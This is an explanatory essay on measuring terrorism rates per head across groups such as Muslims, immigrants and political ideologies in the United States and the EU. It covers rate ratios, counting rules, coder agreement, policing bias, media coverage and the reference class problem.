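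Many people use a shortcut and divide s by p. For group B this gives 0.4 / 0.2, or 2. This correctly compares B's rate with the average for the whole population, including B, rather than with the rate for everyone else. The shortcut and the rate ratio always fall on the same side of 1, but they can differ greatly. A group with 80 per cent of the population and 95 per cent of the attackers has a shortcut value of 1.19, which looks like a small difference, but its members attack at 4.75 times the rate of everyone else. The shortcut cannot exceed 1/p, so this group's value could not be above 1.25 even if it carried out every attack. Multiplying s/p by (1 − p)/(1 − s) gives the rate ratio.

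Both calculations can also use attacks or deaths instead of attackers, but this changes what the result means. A ratio based on deaths compares the number of people killed per member of each group, so a man who kills 14 people counts 14 times as much as a man who kills one.

The absolute rate is the number of attacks divided by the number of person-years. One person-year is one person observed for one year, so three million people observed for ten years make 30 million person-years.

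### Deaths in the United States after 9/11, as counted in 2015

In June 2015 New America reported that jihadists had killed 26 people in the United States since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and other extremists had killed 48. The Intercept's *The Greatest Obstacle to Anti-Muslim Fearmongering and Bigotry* took these figures as proof that politicians and the press had exaggerated the threat from Muslims, and called the danger of "radical Islam" to the average American trivial. It also quoted the terrorism scholar John Horgan, from The New York Times's coverage of the figures, on a growing acceptance that the jihadist threat "has been overblown".

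Gherkin (2015), in *Absolute and Relative Ideological Terrorism in the United States*, objected that the newspaper had ignored the size of the groups. The Pew Research Center estimated that Muslims made up 0.9 per cent of Americans in 2014. Gherkin argued that if Muslims and non-Muslims were equally likely to turn to terrorism, non-Muslim extremists should have killed 99 times as many people as Muslim extremists. They had killed twice as many, which Gherkin said "implies that an average Muslim is 45 times more likely" to commit a terrorist act.

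Gherkin was right to account for population, but his arithmetic is off. If Muslims are 0.9 per cent of the population, there are 99.1 / 0.9, or about 110, non-Muslims for each Muslim. The figure would be 99 if Muslims were exactly 1 per cent. The results below use 110 in the formula, with the deaths and lethal attacks that he quotes from The New York Times.

| | Jihadist | Other | Share divided by population share | Ratio per head |
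|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 26 | 48 | 39 | 60 |
| Lethal attacks | 7 | 19 | 30 | 41 |

Gherkin does not show how he got 45. If he used 99, he would have got 54 from deaths and 36 from attacks, and 45 is halfway between them. His claim is about who is likely to commit an act of terror, which fits attacks better than deaths, so 41 is the figure that best matches it.

The ratio of 41 compares two very low rates. The United States had about 320 million inhabitants in 2015, of whom some 2.9 million were Muslims by Pew's estimate. Over the thirteen and three-quarter years of the count, that gives roughly 40 million person-years for Muslims and 4.4 billion for everyone else. (These totals are a little high because the population was smaller in the early years.) Jihadists carried out one lethal attack for every 5.7 million Muslim person-years, or about one every two years in a Muslim population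 larger than Chicago's. Other extremists carried out one for every 230 million non-Muslim person-years. Jihadist attacks caused one death for every 1.5 million Muslim person-years, and other extremist attacks caused one for every 91 million non-Muslim person-years.

Gherkin's result and The New York Times's report are both true, although he believed they were exact opposites. New America's totals show which kind of extremist had killed more people since 9/11, and group sizes don't affect that comparison. The Intercept went beyond those totals if it meant to show that Muslims were no more likely to kill than other Americans. The ratio of 60 does not mean that jihadists are a large danger to anyone, because both rates are very small.

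The calculation also assumes that every jihadist was one of the Muslims counted in Pew's survey and that every other killer was a non-Muslim, which New America's data cannot confirm. The result depends, too, on whose count is used. The sociologist Charles Kurzman, who tracks terrorism by Muslim-Americans, reports in *Annual Report* that it had caused 50 deaths since 9/11 by the end of 2014, nearly twice New America's figure for jihadists. With the same 48 deaths by others, his count would raise the ratio from 60 to about 115. It would hardly change the absolute danger, because more than 200,000 Americans were murdered in the same period. The timing of the count also matters. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and adding those deaths to New America's count would have raised the ratio for deaths from 60 to 92.

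### Killers born in the United States and abroad

The second Trump administration's arguments over immigration revived a comparison by birthplace. According to the Cato Institute, native-born Americans have committed 6.3 terrorist murders since 9/11 for every one by a foreign-born terrorist. A reader might well take this to mean that the native-born are the more dangerous group. But there are also about 6.3 native-born Americans for every immigrant. With immigrants at 13.7 per cent of the population, the figure that Cato used in 2021, the formula gives

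(1 / 6.3) / (13.7 / 86.3) = 0.159 / 0.159 = 1.0.

So the two groups have killed at the same rate per head. The immigrant share of the population rose over the period, so the ratio shifts a little with the share used, from 1.16 at 12 per cent to 0.90 at 15 per cent. Adding up the person-years for each year separately would be more careful, but it would not move the ratio far from 1.

Counting from 1975 gives a very different picture. The Cato Institute attributes 3,046 murders to foreign-born terrorists from 1975 to the end of 2024. Nowrasteh's list of politically motivated killers of all origins has 3,577 deaths up to the end of 2025, which leaves about 530 for the native-born. That figure is approximate because the two datasets end a year apart, and because Nowrasteh included doubtful cases in the foreign-born data, to avoid understating the risk, but excluded them from the later list. Immigrants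 averaged roughly 10 per cent of the population over the period.

| Period | Murders by the foreign-born | Murders by the native-born | Immigrant share used | Ratio per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 9/11 | 1 | 6.3 | 13.7% | 1.0 |
| Since 1975 | 3,046 | about 530 | 10% | 52 |
| Since 1975, without 9/11 | 67 | about 530 | 10% | 1.1 |

Excluding the nineteen 9/11 hijackers reduces the ratio from 52 to close to 1. Someone can therefore argue that immigrants are dangerous by counting from 1975, or argue the opposite by counting from 12 September 2001. Both figures are accurate, but which is the better guide to the future depends on how likely another attack on that scale is, and fifty years of data with only one such attack cannot settle that.

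Nowrasteh's rules raise the foreign-born total. When native-born and foreign-born attackers act together, he attributes all the victims to the foreign-born attackers. The Cato Institute explains that all 14 deaths in the San Bernardino shooting therefore count against the foreign-born wife, although her husband was born in the United States. Those deaths are about a fifth of the 67 murders by foreign-born attackers, excluding 9/11. Dividing the victims equally between the couple would lower the ratio in the table's last row from 1.1 to 1.0.

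Cato's published odds need converting before they can be compared with these ratios. Cato puts the current annual chance of dying in an attack by a foreign-born terrorist at about 1 in 85 million, and the average since 1975 at 1 in 4.6 million. These figures measure the risk to US residents, not the rate at which immigrants kill. Dividing them by immigrants' share of the population gives annual murders per immigrant. With a share of 13.7 per cent, the current risk works out at one murder a year for every 12 million immigrants. With a share of 10 per cent, the average since 1975, including 9/11, works out at one for every 460,000.

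Two groups can cause equal numbers of deaths per head and still differ in how many of their members plan attacks. An essay by RAND, a research organisation, identified 178 people who had planned or carried out jihadist attacks in the United States since 9/11, of whom only 86 were US-born citizens. If all the others were born abroad, immigrants were between six and seven times as likely per head to appear on RAND's list. The Cato Institute examined the Justice Department's list of 627 convictions in international terrorism cases up to the end of 2015. It found that only 70 were for planning or carrying out an attack on US soil, and that 40 of those 70 people were foreign-born, which makes the rate per head about 8 times as high for immigrants. The absolute rate is again tiny, since 40 people in fourteen years, among some 40 million immigrants, is about 1 in 14 million a year.

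Those higher ratios come partly from the choice of list. RAND counted jihadists, and the Justice Department's list covers international terrorism, so both leave out white supremacists, anti-government militants and others, who are mostly native-born. Cato's 6.3 covers terrorists of every ideology. A ratio that counted the people involved in all terrorism would settle the matter, but Cato stopped counting native-born terrorists after its 2019 edition. It did so partly because of the cost, and partly because analysts would have to decide which of the thousands of people in the riots after George Floyd's murder in 2020 and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 were terrorists.

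Birthplace is also a poor stand-in for religion. Nowrasteh (2026), in *Legal Migrants Aren’t Ticking Time Bombs*, recalls that several commentators and politicians blamed immigration after Shamsud-Din Jabbar drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 and killed 14 people. Jabbar was born in Texas to a Baptist family and had converted to Islam. His victims are counted under Islamists in a table of ideologies and under the native-born in a table of birthplaces, so a ratio calculated from one table can't be used to infer a ratio for the other.

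### Immigrants in the Capitol riot

Although Cato kept the Capitol rioters out of its terrorism figures, it did compare their birthplaces with the country's. Immigrants made up 3.7 per cent of the rioters and 13.7 per cent of the population, as Nowrasteh (2021), in *Few Immigrants Among Capitol Insurrectionists*, reported four weeks after the riot. The formula gives

(3.7 / 96.3) / (13.7 / 86.3) = 0.038 / 0.159 = 0.24.

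An immigrant was therefore about a quarter as likely as a native-born American to be among the rioters. Dividing 3.7 by 13.7 gives 0.27, which is close to the rate ratio because both shares are small.

Few people in either group took part. If 2,000 people entered the Capitol, a common estimate, about 74 were immigrants and 1,926 were native-born. That is roughly 1 in 610,000 immigrants and 1 in 150,000 native-born Americans. Claiming that native-born Americans are prone to insurrection would be as unsound as claiming that immigrants are prone to terrorism, because in both cases more than 99.99 per cent of the group did no such thing.

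The figure of 3.7 per cent can only describe the rioters whom investigators or journalists had identified by early February 2021, and people who were easier to trace may have differed from the rest. It also describes a single riot, whose crowd had come to support a president who had campaigned against immigration. Many immigrants are not citizens and cannot vote, so a low ratio was to be expected at this event and would not carry over to political violence in general. Together with the ratios of 1.0 for deaths since 9/11 and about 8 for convictions over planned attacks, this low ratio suggests that no single number shows how violent immigrants are compared with the native-born, since each ratio applies to a particular kind of violence, period and way of counting.

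### Europol's figures for 2025

Rates per head are harder to calculate for Europe than for most of the American cases, because Europol sorts attacks by ideology and no census counts the followers of an ideology. Of the 45 attacks in 2025, 12 were left-wing or anarchist and 5 were right-wing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU report shows half of terror attacks were Islamist*. The article gives no exact number of jihadist attacks, but its headline calls them half of the total and its text calls them a majority, which would both be true if there were 23.

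The left-wing total of 12 is 2.4 times the right-wing total of 5. The ratio per head is the same only if Europe has as many people on the left as on the right, and whether it does depends on how the two camps are defined. A poll might supply numbers of left-wing and right-wing voters, but hardly any of them belong to the milieus the attackers come from. Without a population to divide by, the totals show which kind of attack the police dealt with more often, but they don't support conclusions about people who hold left-wing or right-wing views.

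The obvious denominator for jihadist attacks is the Muslim population, but its size is uncertain. Several member states, including France, do not ask about religion in their censuses, and estimates for the EU as a whole are usually around 5 per cent. If Muslims are 5 per cent of the population and jihadists carried out half of the attacks, the ratio of the rates per head is 1 / (5 / 95), or 19. At 4 per cent it would be 24, and at 7 per cent it would be 13. These ratios hold only if the attackers in all the other categories were non-Muslims, which nobody has checked. The attack counts also include foiled attacks, so the ratios partly reflect where the police and intelligence services were looking.

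The EU has about 450 million inhabitants. On the same assumptions, there was about one jihadist attack, successful or not, for every million Muslims in 2025, and one attack of any other kind for every 19 million non-Muslim residents. The 45 attacks killed six people, or one in 75 million inhabitants.

Citizenship is the one characteristic for which both halves of the calculation come from official counts, though only for arrests. Of the 398 people whose citizenship the newspaper reports, 259 were EU citizens and 139 were not. Its wording, that most of those arrested were EU citizens, is true and could easily mislead, because EU citizens are well over 90 per cent of the population. Non-EU citizens are between 6 and 7 per cent of it. At 6.5 per cent the ratio is

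(139 / 259) / (6.5 / 93.5) = 0.537 / 0.070 = 7.7.

The police made 486 arrests, and the citizenship of 88 suspects is missing. Without those 88, the arrest rate was about 1 in 210,000 for non-EU citizens and 1 in 1.6 million for EU citizens. The ratio of the two rates would fall to about 6 if all 88 were EU citizens and rise to about 13 if none were, so non-EU citizens were over-represented among those arrested in either case. Many of the arrests were not for attacks, so the ratio for attacks could be higher or lower. Europol does not publish the attackers' citizenship, which would be needed to calculate it.

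## What is counted as an attack, and under which label

How much more often one group attacks than another depends partly on what the analyst counts. In New America's figures from 2015, the rate per head for Muslims in the United States was 60 times the rate for non-Muslims when counting deaths from terrorist attacks, and 41 times when counting lethal attacks. *Why Do Some Terrorist Attacks Receive More Media Attention Than Others?* (Kearns, Betus and Lemieux, 2019) counts all 136 attacks in the country that the GTD lists for 2006 to 2015, whether or not anyone died. Muslims carried out 17 of them, or 12.5 per cent, according to an Our World in Data article of the same title. With 110 non-Muslims for every Muslim, the ratio of attacks per head is 17/119 × 110, or about 16.

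The unit probably explains much of the drop from 60 to 16, but it may not explain all of it, because the two counts cover different years and come from different compilers. As far as the counts can be compared, attacks by Muslims were more often lethal, and the lethal ones killed more people on average.

### Five units of counting

| Unit | What it measures | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
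| Attacks | How often violence occurs | Gives arson in an empty office the same weight as a massacre; the total depends on where one attack ends and the next begins |
| Attackers | How many people took part, which is the number a group's rate requires | Misses attackers whom nobody identified |
| Deaths | The gravest harm | Misses injuries, damage and failed attacks; a few massacres dominate the total |
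| Foiled plots | Violence that the police believe they prevented | Misses plots the police never found; includes some that would have come to nothing |
| Prosecutions | What prosecutors were able and willing to charge | Misses attackers who died; includes people who never planned an attack |

The figures for the attacks of 11 September 2001 vary widely with the unit counted. Nowrasteh's analysis counts them as one attack because it treats a day's coordinated violence as a single event, while the GTD counts four, one for each plane. The 19 hijackers make up 9 per cent of the killers on the Cato list but caused 83 per cent of the deaths. A count of prosecutions would leave them out because they all died.

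Most people who plan or attempt an attack kill nobody. Nowrasteh's separate list of foreign-born terrorists includes people who only intended to attack the United States. It contains 237 people since 1975, more than the 208 killers of every origin on the February 2026 list. Faisal Shahzad, a Pakistani immigrant whose attempted attack failed, belongs on the foreign-born list but not on the list of killers.

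Some official lists mix attacks with arrests and sentencings. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Terror Snapshot Updated* (2025) includes all three within one week of November 2025. It lists the shooting of two National Guard members near the White House, and the arrest of a man for setting a woman on fire on a Chicago train in what the committee calls an unprovoked attack. It also lists the sentencing of Abdullah Haji Zada, who had received rifles for an attack that ISIS supporters planned for Election Day in 2024. Adding up such entries doesn't give the number of attacks, and may count one case several times as it moves from arrest to sentence.

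Prosecution totals can be an even poorer measure of attacks. TRAC's *National Internal Security/Terrorism Prosecutions for March 2026* (2026), from a service that publishes federal enforcement data, lists the main charge in each new case in this category. The most common was drug conspiracy, with eight cases, followed by seven under a law on interstate threats and extortion. Two people were charged with returning to the country after deportation, and one with stealing trade secrets. Drug cases alone could therefore raise the total.

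### Counting only murders

Nowrasteh counts only people whom terrorists murdered, and his February 2026 study gives the results in three ways.

| Attacks included | Killers | Deaths | Islamist | Right-wing | Left-wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1975–2025 | 208 | 3,577 | 3,118 (87%) | 363 (10%) | 68 (2%) |
| Without 9/11 | 189 | 598 | 139 (23%) | 363 (61%) | 68 (11%) |
| Without 9/11 and Oklahoma City | 186 | 430 | 139 (32%) | 195 (45%) | 68 (16%) |

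Foreign nationalists, separatists and killers with other or unknown motives caused the other 28 deaths in each row. The left-wing share rises from 2 to 16 per cent although the number of left-wing killings stays the same. Right-wing killers caused 5.3 deaths for each death caused by left-wing killers if the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing is included, and 2.9 if it is not.

Nowrasteh first published his figures the day after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was murdered on 10 September 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Liberals rely on skewed studies to claim right-wing violence is more common* (2025) criticised a widely quoted table for leaving out 9/11 as an outlier but keeping Oklahoma City, which raised the right's share of deaths from 11 to 63 per cent. The criticism of that table was fair. Nowrasteh now prefers the version that excludes both attacks, but deciding how much weight to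 give a few very large attacks is harder than deciding which rows to include in a table.

Nowrasteh counts murders mainly for practical reasons. Journalists and police rarely miss a murder, people seldom dispute the number of victims, and one death is comparable with another, whereas injuries range from scratches to amputations. Counting incidents requires deciding whether a man the police stop on his way to an attack counts the same as one who loses his nerve and goes home. The Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Terrorist Killers* (2025) calls a count "unserious" if it gives throwing a sandwich at someone the same weight as killing them. Damage in dollars is no better as a measure, because three attacks account for over 99 per cent of it. Nowrasteh compares his measure to the homicide rate, which criminologists use as a guide to other serious crime.

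The strongest reason to doubt a count of murders as a measure of terrorism is that terrorists often want to frighten people and may not need to kill anyone to do it. Byman and McCabe (2025) point out in *The Difficulty of Coding Terrorism*, written after the dispute over the CSIS report, that arson at a synagogue or vandalism at an abortion clinic can intimidate people as a bombing does. The Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front carried out hundreds of attacks on logging operations, building sites and laboratories without hurting anyone. CSIS also excludes most such attacks, so even a database of incidents can miss them.

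Counting only deaths affects how left-wing and right-wing violence compare. The Washington Examiner argues that arson, assault and vandalism are typical tactics of left-wing militants, so a count of deaths leaves out much of what they do. It also objects to the starting date of 1975, which excludes the bombings by the Weather Underground, a Marxist group, in the early 1970s. Nowrasteh replies that those bombings killed nobody except three members who blew themselves up by accident. That is a good answer about which side killed more people, but it supports the critics' point about how many people on each side turned to violence, because a group could carry out bombings for years and never appear on his list.

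Death counts also don't measure political effect. Kirk's murder added one death to the list and changed federal policy, while attacks that killed dozens have had little effect. The Cato Institute's summary of the study calls this the best criticism of it. Nowrasteh says he would give prominent victims more weight if he knew a non-arbitrary way to do it.

Death counts also make groups harder to compare, because the number of deaths depends on weapons, skill, medical care and luck. If two groups of equal size each produce one gunman, and one kills 23 people while the other's rifle jams, the groups have the same rate of attacking, but a table of deaths lists 23 for one and none for the other. Counting people who killed or seriously tried to kill would be a better way to compare how often members of each group attack, but compilers would then have to judge who was serious.

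### Which killings belong on the list

Even when counting only murders, someone must decide which were terrorism. Nowrasteh counts a murder as terrorism only if the killer planned the attack and acted for a political, religious or social goal, so holding extreme opinions is not enough.

The rule excludes many hate crimes. In 2023 Travis Ikeguchi started an argument with Lauri Ann Carleton, a California shop owner, about the gay pride flag outside her shop, and shot her dead. Nowrasteh thinks this was plausibly a hate crime but not terrorism, because the killing grew out of a quarrel and had no wider aim. He admits that the distinction is hard to draw and may have caused errors. Byman and McCabe use a somewhat different test, asking whether a reasonable person could expect news of the violence to reach a wider group and affect how it behaves.

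The rule also excludes some killers with well-documented extremist beliefs. Joe and Jerry Kane were "sovereign citizens", members of a movement that rejects the authority of the government. When police pulled them over in 2010, Joe Kane shot and killed two officers. Nowrasteh leaves them out because the killings arose from a traffic stop. He also leaves out Richard Poplawski, a white nationalist who killed three police officers in Pittsburgh in 2009, because Poplawski's beliefs don't seem to have prompted the shooting.

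Some lists count all killings by extremists, including those not committed for an extremist cause. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compiles one. *Western Far-Right Terrorism in 2025 and Beyond*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, cites the ADL's finding that right-wing extremists committed 76 per cent of extremist killings from 2015 to 2024. The Washington Examiner found a robbery, a prison escape plot and a family custody dispute among the ADL's cases. It also noted the ADL's remark that white supremacists, who often have racist tattoos, "are frequently easily identifiable". If so, a count by affiliation will more often miss extremists without such tattoos.

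These rules produce very different ratios of right-wing to left-wing killings:

- The ADL shares that the Washington Examiner quotes, 76 and 4 per cent, make it 19 to 1.
- A 2024 report by the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, gives 520 and 78 deaths since 1990, or 6.7 to 1.
- Nowrasteh's ratio is 5.3 to 1 with every attack included.

The Justice Department's count starts 15 years later than Nowrasteh's and ends earlier, but includes 157 more right-wing deaths. Critics have called his list biased against the right. He replied, according to Baptist News Global's *Conservatives condemn report citing conservative political violence*, that by the department's figures he had undercounted right-wing killings far more than left-wing ones.

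Nowrasteh doesn't always follow his own rule of counting only attackers who were definitely political. He counts Rahmanullah Lakanwal, the Afghan immigrant accused of the shooting near the White House, as an Islamist because Lakanwal allegedly shouted "Allahu Akbar". When the study appeared, investigators had found no writings or contacts that pointed to Islamism, prosecutors had not charged him with terrorism, and the coders disagreed about him. Nowrasteh calls the label provisional. Nobody knows why Thomas Crooks shot at Donald Trump in 2024 and killed a man in the crowd, but Nowrasteh counts him too, under the label "unknown".

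Counting three disputed cases differently would lower the ratio in the last row of the table from 2.9 to 2.5. Critics wanted Nowrasteh to add Darrell Brooks, who posted anti-white messages and killed six people at a Christmas parade in Waukesha, Wisconsin. The left-wing total would rise to 75 if it included those six deaths and the one caused by Andrew Stack, who flew a plane into a tax office and left a manifesto with ideas from both sides. The right-wing total would fall to 186 if it excluded the eight people killed at spas near Atlanta by Robert Long, who blamed his sex addiction.

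The opposite choices would add the five police officers whom Joe Kane and Poplawski killed to the right-wing total. They would also remove from the left-wing total Colin Ferguson and Roland Smith, who killed 13 people between them in the 1990s and whose hostility to white people would put them on the left under Nowrasteh's definitions. The totals would then be 200 deaths for the right and 55 for the left, a ratio of 3.6. The right has more deaths under either set of choices, but the ratio is not reliable to one decimal place.

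### Who assigns the ideology

After deciding which killers to include, a researcher has to assign each one an ideology. Nowrasteh counts white supremacy, anti-communism, opposition to abortion and opposition to vaccines as right-wing, and communism, black supremacy, animal rights and environmentalism as left-wing. He gives a killer with two motives a primary and a secondary label. For instance, he labels four Cuban-born opponents of Castro primarily as right-wing and secondarily as foreign nationalists.

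To check his judgement, Nowrasteh had three other people label the killers separately: two former Cato interns and an undergraduate from Dartmouth College. The coders agreed 95.7 per cent of the time. Some agreement would happen by chance, so he also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the coders agree, and Pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree if they assigned labels at random. Kappa is 0 if the coders do no better than chance and 1 if they always agree. Nowrasteh's kappa is 0.939. With an observed agreement of 95.7 per cent, this implies a chance agreement of about 30 per cent, since (0.957 − 0.295) / (1 − 0.295) = 0.939.

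This very high agreement shows only that the coders applied the same instructions in the same way. According to the Cato Institute's summary, Nowrasteh gave the other three his definitions and his list of killers. They could not object to a definition or add a killer he had missed. If the instructions had put incels on the left, four careful coders would have agreed just as well.

Incels, or "involuntary celibates", belong to an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. Nowrasteh and CSIS both put them on the right, Nowrasteh because their beliefs include misogyny and support for hierarchy. The Washington Examiner objects that incels lean slightly left, citing a 2022 University of Texas poll in which 44.7 per cent called themselves left of centre and 38.9 per cent right of centre. But the poll describes the politics of incels in general, most of whom have attacked nobody,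 while the label describes a killer's motive, so no result from the poll could settle which label is right. A separate category for incels would avoid the argument. Nowrasteh says there are so few of these killers that moving them to another category barely changes the results.

Other motives are just as hard to categorize. The gunmen who attacked El Paso in 2019 and Buffalo in 2022 combined white supremacy with environmental concerns, and blamed immigrants and minorities for overpopulation. CSIS counts both attacks as right-wing. It has traditionally classed violence over Israel and Palestine as ethno-nationalist, but Byman and McCabe accept that some recent anti-Israel violence is closer to the left, and that some grows out of an older antisemitism more common on the far right. Changing this rule would change the left-wing total even if the violence stayed the same.

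The Cato Institute corrected its list after readers identified killers who should not have been on it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reproduced the first total as 3,599 deaths, and Cato later gave that total as 3,597. The total is now 3,577. More than 20 deaths must have been removed, because the new list covers almost four more months and includes at least one later killing.

Some of the errors came from Nowrasteh's rule of including doubtful cases, which he had carried over from his work on foreign-born terrorism. Including them is cautious when estimating the total risk, but in a comparison of deaths by ideology, each doubtful case raises one ideology's share and lowers the others', so he dropped the rule. The corrections slightly lowered the right-wing total and slightly raised the left-wing one.

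### Ideology and population

Even perfect ideological labels would not give the numerator of a group's rate, because "right-wing" describes a motive and "Muslim" describes a population. To compare populations, the analyst needs a table that sorts the same attackers by both group and motive.

In the imaginary town, six of the ten attackers come from group A and four from group B. Suppose five attacked for cause X, which people associate with group B, and five for cause Y.

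| | Cause X | Cause Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Group B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

An attack record sorted by ideology contains only the bottom row, the number of attackers for each ideology. An analyst who assumes that everyone who attacked for X belongs to B, and everyone who attacked for Y belongs to A, gets five attackers from each group. With 200 people in B and 800 in A, the analyst calculates that B's attack rate is 4 times A's, when it is actually 2.67 times. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the bottom row, which would be the same if B had produced all ten attackers or none.

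People easily assume that an Islamist attacker is an immigrant. Shamsud-Din Jabbar, who carried out the New Orleans truck attack, was a convert born in Texas. Politicians and reporters took him for an immigrant because his motive was Islamist and his name sounded foreign. News that his truck had recently crossed the border from Mexico seemed to confirm their assumption, but the truck was a rental that an earlier customer had driven to Mexico and back.

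Nowrasteh adds that Jabbar drew inspiration from a December 2024 attack in Germany by Taleb Al-Abdulmohsen, who had an Islamic name but detested Islam. A coder who went by names would label both men "Muslim", while one who went by motive would label only Jabbar "Islamist".

The same problem arises on the right. According to the Washington Examiner, Cato's first list labelled Solomon Henderson, who attacked his high school in Antioch, Tennessee, as right-wing. Henderson was a black 17-year-old with incel, antisemitic and occult beliefs. Anyone who used right-wing killings to measure violence by white Americans would include his attack and those of the Cuban exiles, although Henderson was not white and the exiles may not have been.

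A reader can use the Cato list to tabulate motive by citizenship at birth. Comparing Muslims with non-Muslims, or white with black Americans, would require researching the 208 killers one by one.

### Uneven detection

Counts of foiled plots and prosecutions depend on where the police look. Byman and McCabe write that American agencies have paid disproportionate attention to some ideologies, especially Islamism after 9/11, so jihadist plots are more likely to come to light than others. They say the bias is worst for plots that might never have led to an attack without the government's involvement.

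Many of these cases involved informants or undercover agents. BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis* describes a study of 580 terrorism prosecutions after 9/11 by the legal scholar Jesse Norris and the sociologist Hanna Grol-Prokopczyk. An informant or undercover agent took part in 317 of them, and most of those 317 showed signs of entrapment, meaning agents may have induced someone to commit a crime he would not otherwise have committed. Agents used such methods more often against jihadists and left-wing extremists than against the far right. The *GW Extremism Tracker*, from George Washington University's Program on Extremism, reports that more than half of ISIS cases also involved an informant or undercover agent.

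A later article on the same prosecutions, *Racial and Other Sociodemographic Disparities in Terrorism Sting Operations* (2019), examined which of 316 defendants in informant cases had faced the most questionable tactics. Black Muslims were the group most consistently at risk. White Muslims were no more at risk than white non-Muslims on three of the four measures. The measures are signs of entrapment that the researchers coded from case records, and no court had ruled on most of them. But the findings suggest that the number of plots in a record depends partly on whom agents approached.

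An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose groups X and Y are the same size and each produces ten real plots, but the police watch X more closely.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Real plots | 10 | 10 |
| Plots the police foil | 8 | 3 |
| Attacks that go ahead | 2 | 7 |
| Sting cases with no earlier plot | 6 | 0 |
| All recorded plots and attacks | 16 | 10 |

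X and Y are equally violent, but Y looks 3.5 times as violent as X in a list of completed attacks, and X looks 1.6 times as violent as Y in a list that includes plots. Uneven policing can therefore bias a comparison in either direction, depending on what is counted, and an analyst who has both kinds of list should report both ratios. Uneven policing could also distort the ratio of about 8 between immigrants and the native-born for convictions over planned attacks, and Europol's totals, which include foiled attacks.

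American law adds another imbalance. The secretary of state can designate a foreign organisation as terrorist, which makes it a crime to give it material support, including by trying to join it. No such procedure exists for domestic groups, so prosecutors can charge an ISIS supporter with a terrorism offence long before any violence, but often have to charge other extremists under ordinary criminal law.

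*Homegrown* (Hughes, Vitro and colleagues, 2026), a report from NCITE, the counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, counts 272 people whom federal prosecutors charged with ISIS-related crimes from 2014 to 2025. About 73 per cent of the cases ended under the material support law. NCITE's *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025) describes the 764 network, which abuses children online and which the United States has not designated as a terrorist organisation. The FBI had more than 350 open investigations into 764 and similar groups in December 2025, but prosecutors have fewer charges to choose from. A project at the same university is studying how this difference affects when the authorities intervene. A count of terrorism charges alone would include many ISIS supporters and few members of 764, regardless of how many people in each group were dangerous.

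NCITE's count of ISIS defendants made news in September 2026, when it had reached 280. *What A New Report Reveals About ISIS Prosecutions In America* (Welborn, 2026) gives the main finding, that 231 of the 280, or 82.5 per cent, were US citizens or lawful permanent residents. The Washington Examiner's headline was *Most ISIS-linked federal defendants are US citizens* (Crozier, 2026). Neither version shows that most of the defendants were born in the United States, because citizens include naturalised immigrants and permanent residents are foreign nationals. For example, the 82.5 per cent includes Haji Zada, an Afghan citizen with permanent residence.

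The figure is also a group's share, so interpreting it requires the group's size. If about 5 per cent of people in the country are neither citizens nor permanent residents, the rate ratio for that group is (49/231) / (5/95), or about 4. This is rough because American courts have also tried ISIS members captured abroad who never lived in the country. Most defendants were citizens or permanent residents, but residents who were neither were more likely per head to be charged. The ratio measures charges, which are affected by uneven policing, rather than attacks.

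### The word "terrorism" and the news

The public is also more likely to call an attack terrorism when the perpetrator is Muslim, according to a 2017 study by Huff and Kertzer that Kearns, Betus and Lemieux cite. In another 2017 study, West and Lloyd found similar results using news stories about real crimes. A fixed definition should keep this tendency out of a database, but the coders work from articles whose writers may share it.

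Kearns and colleagues measured how an attacker's religion affected the amount of coverage. They searched the LexisNexis newspaper archive and CNN's website for stories about each of the 136 attacks. With target type, number of deaths and whether police made an arrest held constant, attacks by Muslims received 357 per cent more coverage on average, or about 4.6 times as much. *When Is It 'Terrorism'?* cites Kearns as saying that a non-Muslim attacker would have to kill about seven more people to get the same attention.

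Without these adjustments the gap is even wider. According to Our World in Data, Muslims carried out 12.5 per cent of the attacks, and those attacks received half of all the coverage, seven times as much per attack as the others. Part of the gap probably reflects deaths and arrests, which attract reporters whoever the attacker is.

The researchers took their list of attacks from the GTD, so their results can't show how many attacks the GTD missed because no reporter covered them. The results do show how much news coverage can distort a comparison between groups. In the GTD, the number of attacks per head in these years is about 16 times as high for Muslims as for non-Muslims. Someone who mistook the volume of coverage for the number of attacks would put that ratio at 110.

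## Which population to divide by

In the GTD's figures for 2006 to 2015, Muslims in the United States carried out about 16 times as many attacks per head as non-Muslims. That calculation divided by the whole Muslim population, including children. An analyst could have divided by Muslim men, by Muslims under 40 or by Muslims who sympathised with the attackers, and the same 17 attacks would have given a different rate each time. Statisticians call the population they divide by the reference class, and attack data can't show which one to use.

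### One person in many groups

Shamsud-Din Jabbar, the New Orleans attacker, was an American, a Texan, an army veteran and a Muslim, so his attack adds one to the numerator for each of those groups. The denominators are roughly 340 million Americans, 31 million Texans, 17 million veterans and perhaps 4 million American Muslims. All four rates are correct, and the highest is about 85 times the lowest.

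Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In an early example, the Victorian logician John Venn supposed that nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it. Both statistics apply to an Englishman with consumption, but the first implies that he would probably suffer there and the second that he would probably benefit.

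The problem is usually raised as an objection to the view that probabilities are simply proportions. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions. He split it into two problems, the first of which is what the probability of an event really is. He thinks this one disappears once people accept that every probability is conditional on something. P(attacker | Texan) and P(attacker | veteran) don't contradict each other, any more than a town's distances from two different cities do. The second problem is which of these probabilities a person should rely on, and Hájek concedes that this one remains.

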